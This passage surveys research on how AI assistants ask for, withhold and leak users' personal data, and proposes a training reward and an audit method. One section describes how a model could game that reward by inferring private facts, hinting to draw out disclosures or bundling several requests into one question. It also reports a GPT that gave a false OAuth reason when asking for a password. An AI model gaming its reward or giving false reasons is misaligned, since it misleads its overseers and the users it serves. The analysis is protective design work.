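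Most research on restraint has started from contextual integrity. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues trained models on about 700 invented tasks. Each task specifies the sender, recipient, subject and terms of an information flow, and marks which of the user's details the model may share. The model reasons about the setting, then does the task, such as writing a message for the user. It earns reward for including the permitted details and leaving out the others.

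The training reduced inappropriate disclosure while keeping the models useful. The gains carried over to PrivacyLens, an existing test with human annotations that covers leaks through an assistant's actions as well as its words. *It Takes Two* (2026) reuses the same tasks to generate written feedback for a model on what it should and shouldn't share. One principle in that feedback is proportionality, which requires that the information shared not be excessive for the task.

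This training teaches a model what to tell other people about a user. A developer could adapt it to questions by hiding some of the permitted details and rewarding the model for requesting them. But a permitted detail isn't always needed. For example, a pharmacy assistant may be permitted to know that a customer is pregnant, but doesn't need to know it if she only wants plasters. The developer would therefore have to relabel the details by whether they change the result.

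### Twin-world training

A model can also reveal a fact without stating it. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a shopping agent messages that mixed a user's request with private background. In one case, a retired customer whose pension fund had collapsed wanted cheap gardening gloves. When the store's assistant asked about the customer's circumstances, the agent didn't mention the pension but said the customer had financial difficulties. In another task, the same agent described a spouse's gender transition as "a personal transition".

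Their method, published in October, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a twin of the user's message with the same request but different private details. The collapsed pension becomes a small side business, for example.
2. The agent shops in both versions, or worlds.
3. A second model, the distinguisher, receives everything the store could observe, including searches, messages and the contents of the cart. It estimates which world the agent was in.
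4. The agent earns reward for completing the task and loses reward when its behavior gives the true world away.

For each outside observer, the reward is

Reward = task success − λ × log[Pr(observed behavior | true world) ÷ Pr(observed behavior | twin world)].

The researchers limited the logarithm to between 0 and 3 and set λ to 0.5. If the agent behaves the same in both worlds, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent receives no penalty. The request is identical in both worlds, so the agent can still reveal a shoe size or a price limit that the task depends on.

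The table shows results from the harder shopping test, in which the store's assistant recommends a suitable product only after hearing at least half of the requirements. A different model from the one used in training tried to tell the worlds apart. Its advantage is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 100 if it is always right.

| Training or defense | Observer's advantage | Task success |
|---|---|---|
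| None | 80.9 | 58.6 |
| Prompt asking for privacy | 78.9 | 62.3 |
| Removing private data beforehand | 1.2 | 35.2 |
| Reward for task success only | 91.0 | 87.7 |
| Added penalty for mentioning private facts | 50.8 | 90.2 |
| Twin-world training | 3.1 | 83.8 |

Training for task success alone made the agent leak more private information than no training did. A penalty for mentioning private facts reduced the leak, but the agent kept hinting at them. Twin-world training reduced the leak almost to chance and slightly lowered task success. In a second test, on writing messages, it lowered the observer's advantage from 59.1 to 19.4, so the agent still leaked a good deal.

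The stores were simulated, and each store's assistant asked one scripted question. A real assistant could ask follow-up questions or combine what it learned over several visits. The researchers also ran each version of the training only once.

In these experiments, the store's assistant asks for more information than it needs, and the user's agent learns to withhold the excess. This would help a customer whose agent deals with the shoe shop for her, but it wouldn't make the shop's assistant ask for less. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tests whether an agent requests personal data that its task doesn't need, which is unusual, but it doesn't offer a training method.

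### Models trained to draw out withheld facts

Some researchers train models to get more information out of people. In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to adapt its questioning style to recover facts a user knows but holds back. They tested it on simulated people based on real Chinese criminal cases and told to avoid unfavorable facts. The reward for each question was the share of the still-missing information that the answer supplied.

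Wang and colleagues have legal advice and health care in mind. A lawyer who hasn't heard the worst facts about a case may prepare the wrong defense, and a patient who hides her drinking may get a dangerous prescription. The researchers say that lawyers or clinicians should stay in charge of any real use, and that users should be told what the system does and give informed consent.

De Lima and Yang study interviews that serve an institution's goals, such as oral histories, academic research, court proceedings and journalism. They collected 2,281 real conversations and trained models to question people as the human interviewers had. Their reward counts the people, places, events and other items that come up for the first time in each answer. They warn about leading questions and unequal power. They also recommend data minimization and clear consent, but the reward includes neither.

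Neither reward accounts for sensitivity. De Lima and Yang's reward credits a question if the answer names a former lover, even when the affair is irrelevant to the interview. Wang and colleagues credit only facts in the case record, but they deduct nothing if those facts are sensitive. A reward that accounted for sensitivity would penalize asking about the affair but still favor asking about a hidden fact that matters, such as whether the man with the sore knee takes warfarin, even if he were embarrassed about it. If he declined to answer, a model rewarded for recovering facts would be encouraged to try another approach, while a model penalized for each request would be encouraged to give him a general warning and move on.

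### A candidate reward

A reward for asking well needs to discourage both unnecessary questions and dangerous omissions. One version is

Reward = *T* − 0.5 × *Q* − Σ *s*(*f*) − 20 × *M*.

*T* is task success from 0 to 10, and *Q* is the number of questions. The sum adds the sensitivity, *s*(*f*), of every field *f* that the assistant requested but didn't need. *M* is 1 if the assistant neither asked nor warned about a fact that could make its advice dangerous, and 0 otherwise. None of the training methods above has all four terms. Active Preference Acquisition, which valued questions by their future use, deducts effort and disclosure risk but has no special penalty for a dangerous omission.

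The weights here are invented for illustration, with a sensitivity of 1 for a name and 2 for a date of birth. Suppose the man on warfarin asks three assistants what to take for his knee:

- The first recommends ibuprofen without asking anything.
- The second asks for his name, date of birth and other medicines in one question, then suggests paracetamol and a word with his pharmacist.
- The third asks only whether he takes a blood thinner, then gives the same advice as the second.

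A grader who reads only the transcripts gives each of them 9 for task success, because each ends in clear advice.

| Assistant | Task success | Effort | Unneeded fields | Missed critical fact | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 9 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −11 |
| Asks for three facts | 9 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Asks about blood thinners | 9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |

The dangerous reply would score highest if there were no penalty for missing a critical fact. Without the sensitivity term, the second and third replies would tie, so training wouldn't discourage the model from asking for birth dates. An assistant that suggested paracetamol and warned anyone on a blood thinner against ibuprofen would score 9, because it wouldn't need to ask for any personal information.

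The developer should deduct the 20 points whenever the assistant fails to check or warn, even if that particular simulated user would have been fine. Suppose the deduction applied only when the user takes a blood thinner, and 2% of users do. Staying silent would then lose 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points on average, less than the half point lost by asking, so the model would learn to stay silent.

Someone also has to decide which fields a task doesn't need. For simple tasks, a developer can apply the necessity test to each field or use Zhou and colleagues' search for the least revealing prompt. Both methods work less well for open-ended requests, because it is often unclear what the task includes.

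The sensitivity weights are harder to set. In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent learn each user's balance between privacy and usefulness from her choices and behavior, but they haven't tested the idea. People in the King's College trial willingly answered a friendly chatbot that was collecting their data, so an agent that treated a willing answer as a sign that the user didn't mind would probably set the weights too low.

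### How a model could game it

The candidate reward penalizes questions, so a model could learn to get the same facts in other ways, such as by inferring them. A pharmacy's assistant that guesses from a customer's folic acid that she is pregnant gets no penalty, because it didn't ask. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* describes an inferred attribute as a disclosure that the user never made. Developers could borrow the twin-world method to test for such inferences, by replacing the folic acid with vitamin C and checking whether the assistant's behavior changes. If it does, and the task didn't need the inference, the model should get the same penalty as if it had asked.

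A model could also hint at a personal question without asking it. "A lot of people with knee pain are also going through a stressful time at home" invites the user to talk about his marriage. He might well do so, since the King's College researchers gave their reciprocal chatbot stories about other people for much the same purpose, to get users to talk about themselves. Penalizing the model for every personal fact in his reply would be unfair, because users volunteer many things. A better check would give the same simulated user two replies, one with the hint and one without, and penalize the model for whatever extra he reveals after the hint. That works only if simulated users respond to hints as people do, and simulated users tend to reveal too much anyway.

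The easiest way for a model to game the reward is to bundle several requests into one question, as the second assistant in the table does. It asks for three facts but receives the effort penalty for only one question. A penalty of half a point per fact requested would instead lower its reward from 5.5 to 4.5. A model might then switch to "Tell me a bit about yourself and your health", which names no specific facts, so the penalty would have to depend on the facts that such a question typically brings out.

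Some bundled questions deserve the lower penalty. "Do you take a blood thinner, or have you ever had a stomach ulcer? One yes is enough" mentions two conditions but asks for a single yes or no. If the developer penalized it as two fields, the model could reduce its penalty by half a point by leaving out the ulcer.

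## Auditing what a deployed assistant asks for

A developer who has trained a model to ask for personal information appropriately still doesn't know what it will ask for after an operator adds a system prompt and connects a booking tool. Finding out requires auditing the deployed assistant by comparing the questions it asks with the facts its tasks require. Methods for this exist, but hardly anyone has published such an audit.

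### Running the audit

1. List the tasks that people bring to the assistant. Include some that need no personal information, such as a question about opening hours, and some where a missing fact could lead to an injury.
2. For each task, label every field the assistant might request as critical, needed or unneeded. Do this before reading any conversations, because a question can look reasonable once the assistant has given a reason for it.
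3. Run each task several times, with users who answer everything, users who refuse, and users who hesitate ("Why do you want to know?").
4. Extract every request from the transcripts. Split bundled questions into separate fields, and include forms and vague invitations such as "Tell me a bit about yourself."
5. Compare the requests with the labels.

The users in step 3 can be language models or hired people playing written characters. Simulated users tend to volunteer too much information, which hides the assistant's failure to ask for it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter simulated user that knows the full request but reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant asks about it, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. For an audit, some simulated users should answer irrelevant questions, since real people do.

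*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes an audit of nine chatbots in which each simulated user had a written profile and no conversation had access to any other. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool that can roll a conversation back to an earlier point. An auditor could return to the moment when an assistant asks for a birth date, then try an answer, a refusal and a hesitation in turn.

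That audit accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, so it didn't test the companies' own apps. An audit of what an assistant asks for has to test the finished product, because a request like the shoe shop's may come from the system prompt.

Rare failures take many runs to find. If an assistant misses a critical fact in 1% of conversations, 100 runs have a 63% chance of catching the failure, and 300 have a 95% chance.

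### Five measures for a pharmacy's assistant

In this invented example, an auditor runs six conversations with a pharmacy's assistant. In the log, "(R)" marks a request that came with a true reason, and the numbers are sensitivity levels from 1 to 4. The labels are simplified, since a real pharmacy would list more critical facts for a painkiller.

| Task | User | Fields requested | Unneeded | Critical facts missed |
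|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller for a sore knee | Answers | Blood thinners (R), date of birth | Date of birth (3) | None |
| Painkiller for a sore knee | Refuses both | Blood thinners (R), phone number, then phone number again | Phone number (4) | None |
| Box of plasters | Hesitates | Pregnancy | Pregnancy (4) | None |
| Toddler's dose of paracetamol | Answers | Weight | None | Strength of the syrup |
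| Toddler's dose of paracetamol | Hesitates | Weight (R), strength of the syrup (R) | None | None |
| Delivery of plasters | Refuses phone number only | Home address (R), phone number | Phone number (4) | None |

The auditor counts each field once per conversation, which gives ten requested fields. The two painkiller conversations each have one critical fact, and the two toddler conversations each have two, for a total of six.

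| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded share | Unneeded fields ÷ all fields requested | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Missed critical share | Critical facts neither sought nor covered by a warning ÷ all critical facts | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |
| Sensitivity-weighted excess | Total sensitivity of unneeded fields ÷ conversations | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 |
| Repeats after refusal | Refused fields requested again for the same task ÷ refused fields | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
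| Reasons given | Fields requested with a true reason ÷ all fields requested | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |

The second measure counts warnings so that an assistant doesn't lose credit for a conditional answer. The third divides by conversations instead of by requests, so an assistant can't improve its score by asking for more facts that it does need, as it could on the first.

The auditor shouldn't combine the five results into one score, because good results on reasons and refusals could hide a serious fault. The most serious fault in this log is the missing question about syrup strength, since a parent with a stronger syrup than the assistant assumed would give the child too much.

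The sensitivity levels come from Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, who audited what agents send to outside tools. In their example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer center. They score each call as

Cost = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*,

where the sum covers each private detail in the call. *S* is its sensitivity, *E* is the exposure (from 0.2 if it stays on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data contract), and *N* is 1 if the tool didn't need the detail and 0 if it did. The cancer center's name scores 4, and its street address and ZIP code score 3 each, so the call costs 10. Sending only "New York, NY" would have cost nothing. The pharmacy's figures leave *E* at 1, but an auditor who knew where the answers went could adjust it.

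Li and Xu's levels are debatable, since they put an email address at the same level as a Social Security number. Changing the weights in 110 ways never altered their ranking of privacy tools. Rankings of assistants may be less stable, because one assistant might ask for phone numbers too often and another for diagnoses, and which one looked worse would then depend on the weights. The formula also weights each detail separately and adds the results, so it leaves out the extra risk when several details together identify someone.

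### Deciding what each task needs

All the measures depend on the labels from step 2, except repeats after refusal and reasons given. Labeling by hand is slow, since 50 tasks and 40 possible fields make 2,000 decisions. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves most of the labeling to language models. The paper applies it to an assistant that knows private facts about a user and replies to messages for her.

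In the first stage, three models separately read each statement in the assistant's memory, without seeing a task, and extracted any explicit restriction on the user's plans. The researchers kept every restriction that any of the models found. Of the 300 statements, 66 contained a restriction. In the second stage, the same three models judged whether a reply had to address each restriction in each of ten tasks. All three agreed on 624 of the 660 restriction-task pairs (94.5%), and the researchers decided the other 36 by hand.

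In one example, an invented user, Paula, has type 1 diabetes, and a coordinator asks whether she needs anything from a conference hotel. Her Friday meeting overlapped with checkout time, and all three models decided that the reply had to mention the meeting but not her diabetes. The assistant's reply asked for a refrigerator suitable for insulin, and another model correctly guessed her condition from it. Huang and colleagues count this as a leak, although Paula might well want the refrigerator. They suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medicine.

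An auditor can borrow the two stages but has to change the first. Huang and colleagues told the models not to infer restrictions from medical conditions or general knowledge. "The user takes warfarin" contains no explicit restriction on painkillers, so the first stage would probably extract nothing, and the fact would count as unneeded for every task. That caution suits a study of leaks, but in an audit it would hide the most dangerous failures to ask. The first stage should list any fact that could make an answer wrong or unsafe, using medical or legal knowledge where it applies.

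Agreement between the models also doesn't prove they are right, since all three could make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues checked only the disagreements by hand. For an audit, a pharmacist should also review every critical label and a sample of the unanimous ones.

### How far to trust an automated judge

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, October 2026) gives auditors reasons to be cautious about skipping the labels and having a model judge whether each question in thousands of transcripts was appropriate. It contains 403 scenarios in which an assistant knows something about a user from earlier conversations. Each scenario has one reply that uses the information properly and one that makes a deliberate mistake, such as ignoring a preference that still applies or following one that the user has since changed. A judge reads the history and one reply, then decides whether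 the reply uses the information correctly, too little or too much.

The table shows results for the 100 scenarios that two people also judged.

| Judge | Recognized too little use | Recognized too much use | False alarms on correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |
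| People (average of two) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |

People were far better than the models at noticing when a reply had neglected a relevant fact, but no better at noticing when it used too much information, so human reviewers can miss problems too. Across all the scenarios, the models misclassified 26.6% of the replies that used too little information as using too much. A judge with the same weakness might criticize an assistant for prying when it had failed to ask.

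The benchmark tests how assistants use facts they already have, so the percentages may not apply to questions, and newer models may be better judges. But false alarms would be a problem for any audit in which bad questions are rare. On the full benchmark, Kimi K2.5 recognized 66.5% of errors and raised false alarms on 24.6% of correct replies. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unnecessary, at those rates it would flag about 33 of them along with about 234 good ones, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong.

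An auditor who knows both rates can still estimate the total:

True share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (26.7% − 24.6%) ÷ (66.5% − 24.6%), or 5%, which is correct. But the estimate doesn't show which questions were bad, and a small error in the false-alarm rate would change it a lot, so the auditor should measure the rates by having people label a sample of the audit's own transcripts.

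Highlighting the relevant parts of the history barely helped the judges in PERSEVALBENCH, apparently because they could already find the facts but had trouble weighing them. A model is therefore more useful in step 4, where it only has to list the fields that a message requests. Ordinary software can then compare that list with the labels.

### Two audits of third-party GPTs

The largest audits of real systems examine Actions, which send data out of GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT that outside developers build). Each Action has a written list of the data it accepts, so researchers can study it without talking to the GPT.

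*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) covers 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions they contained in May 2024. A language model sorted the Actions' descriptions into 145 types of data, and it picked the right type about 92% of the time in a check of 2,013 descriptions. Half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more.

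They also found that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. API keys (6.1%) and access tokens (2.2%) were more common than passwords (0.7%). Fewer than 5% of all GPTs had Actions, so the share of all GPTs collecting credentials was well below 1%.

In one test conversation, a task manager called Cax TaskPal asked for a username and password, saying it needed them for OAuth. OAuth lets a user grant an app access without giving it the password, so the reason was false. An audit that checked only whether the assistant gave a reason would have given it credit for this false one.

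This audit also found that only 5.8% of Actions disclosed their data collection, based on software that compared each Action with its privacy policy. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because when people checked the software's work, about 13% of the problems it had flagged were adequate disclosures.

*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,286 GPTs with Actions, many of them collected in April 2024. The Actions had 44,102 parameters, the slots that the model fills with data, and the paper classifies 35% of them as sensitive or identifying. A third of those are web addresses or language settings, and another third can carry a user's whole message. The more obviously personal ones include 779 slots for passwords, 654 for email addresses, 148 for birth dates and 98 for medical history.

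Carrillo and colleagues report that 15% of the GPTs fully disclosed the data they sent, while 37.9% had no working policy or one that mentioned none of that data. The 15% figure overstates how often GPTs disclose the personal data they send, because nearly all of the GPTs it counts sent none. By the paper's counts, only about 40 of the nearly 4,000 GPTs that sent personal data disclosed all of it.

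The researchers also rebuilt three Actions on their own servers to see what data they would receive. One had instructions to replace names with asterisks, but the user's full message arrived unchanged. Another, a résumé builder, had many fields, including salary and past jobs. The model filled as many as it could from what the user had typed and left the rest empty. A developer who adds a field "just in case" will receive that information whenever a user mentions it.

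These audits show what data Actions are set up to receive, not what the assistant asks for. The résumé builder sent a salary if the user had mentioned one, but it may not have asked for it. A GPT could also ask about a user's health without its Actions having a field for the answer. Both collections date from 2024, so they can't show how today's apps behave.

### No large public audit of questions

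Nobody appears to have published a large audit of what deployed chatbots ask people. The King's College trial by Zhan and colleagues is probably the closest, but the researchers designed most of its chatbots to ask for too much. In one conversation, a chatbot suddenly asked for contact information while a participant was talking about relationships with siblings. The researchers could tell this was out of place, but their trial can't show how often a bank's or a shop's assistant does the same.

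There is better evidence on asking too little. Zhang and colleagues analyzed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked important information. The models they tested asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases. Much of the missing information, such as whether the user wanted a text translated or summarized, wasn't personal. Their benchmark also measures whether a model asks a question when the request is already complete, but not how sensitive the question is.

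Most privacy benchmarks measure what a model reveals. Huang and colleagues describe several that check whether an assistant discloses a private fact to the wrong person. Their own test also covers facts that a recipient can infer, but it gives the assistant no way to ask the user anything. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants bring up stored memories when they shouldn't. *PrivacySkills* (2026) comes closer to measuring what an assistant asks for, because it tests whether agents avoid opening personal data they don't need.

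Tests that reward questions have the opposite gap. HealthBench rewards seeking context and ATRBench rewards discovering preferences, but neither deducts points for unnecessary requests. A model could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still ask every customer for a birth date it doesn't need.

### Who can see what

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Every question put to their test accounts, and the traffic from their own browsers | The system prompt, or how often real customers get each question |
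| Operators | Their own prompts, transcripts, refusals and uses of the answers | Other businesses' assistants |
| Providers | System prompts and requests across many businesses, if contracts and retention settings allow | Whether a business needs a field, or what it does with the answer |
| Regulators | Complaints, and any records they can legally obtain | Conversations that nobody kept or complained about |

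Outside testers are the most independent, and they can combine methods. Jazlan and colleagues recorded web traffic from chatbots, and *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes intercepting the data that GPTs send. But testers have to guess which tasks are common. If 90% of a pharmacy's customers ask about opening hours, an audit made up mostly of painkiller questions won't measure how often the assistant makes unneeded requests overall.

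Operators know how common each task is and can see whether anyone used the birth dates they collected. They also have the most to lose from a bad result. An operator could make outside checks easier by publishing its field schema. Testers could then check whether the assistant kept to the schema, and regulators could check whether the stated purposes were plausible.

A model provider could search system prompts for instructions such as "get a date of birth before answering" and compare the results across similar businesses. If 200 shoe shops use its model and three ask every customer for a birth date, those three deserve a closer look. The provider would still have to ask them why, since one might be running an age-restricted promotion.

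Regulators can obtain records that others can't. California's privacy agency, for example, was able to count the people who had given Honda too much information. For routine oversight, *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (2025) proposes technical records of who has access to personal data and how they use it, including after it passes to another company. These would let a regulator see how companies handle data, "or at least how they claim to". Because a company can leave things out of its own records, a regulator would still need to run test conversations.

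### Keeping the audit from becoming a leak

An auditor who collects transcripts to check whether an assistant asked for too many diagnoses also collects the diagnoses that users gave. If the auditor uses a language model to analyze the transcripts, the model's provider may receive them too. Even conversations that people chose to share can be risky to collect. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) analyzed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and found privacy risks in 8,131 of them.

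The simplest way to avoid using anyone's real medical history in an audit is to test the assistant with simulated users and hired testers playing written characters. These tests can reveal most over-asking, but auditors still need real logs to find out how often a problem occurs and to discover tasks they didn't think of.

The operator can record each request for personal information as it happens instead of searching transcripts later. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a log of each private item that an agent sends out, who received it and when. That log also keeps the contents of the tool call, but an audit of questions should leave them out. For example, a row could show that the assistant asked about blood thinners when giving painkiller advice, that it gave a reason and that the user declined, without recording the user's name or any answer.

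Such a log is enough to measure unneeded requests, repeats and reasons, but it has no rows for critical questions the assistant never asked. To find those, a reviewer has to read the conversations and notice, for example, that a man wanted a painkiller, hadn't mentioned his other medicines, and got no warning.

The operator can limit the exposure by drawing a small random sample of conversations on safety-related topics and replacing names, places and dates before anyone reads them. It has to leave in the medical facts the reviewer needs, and a rare illness can identify someone even without a name, so the reviewer should treat the edited transcripts as personal data. The operator can keep them on its own systems, delete them after the review and publish only totals. It should also withhold very small counts, since "one customer asked about HIV medicine in March" could identify someone in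 a small town.
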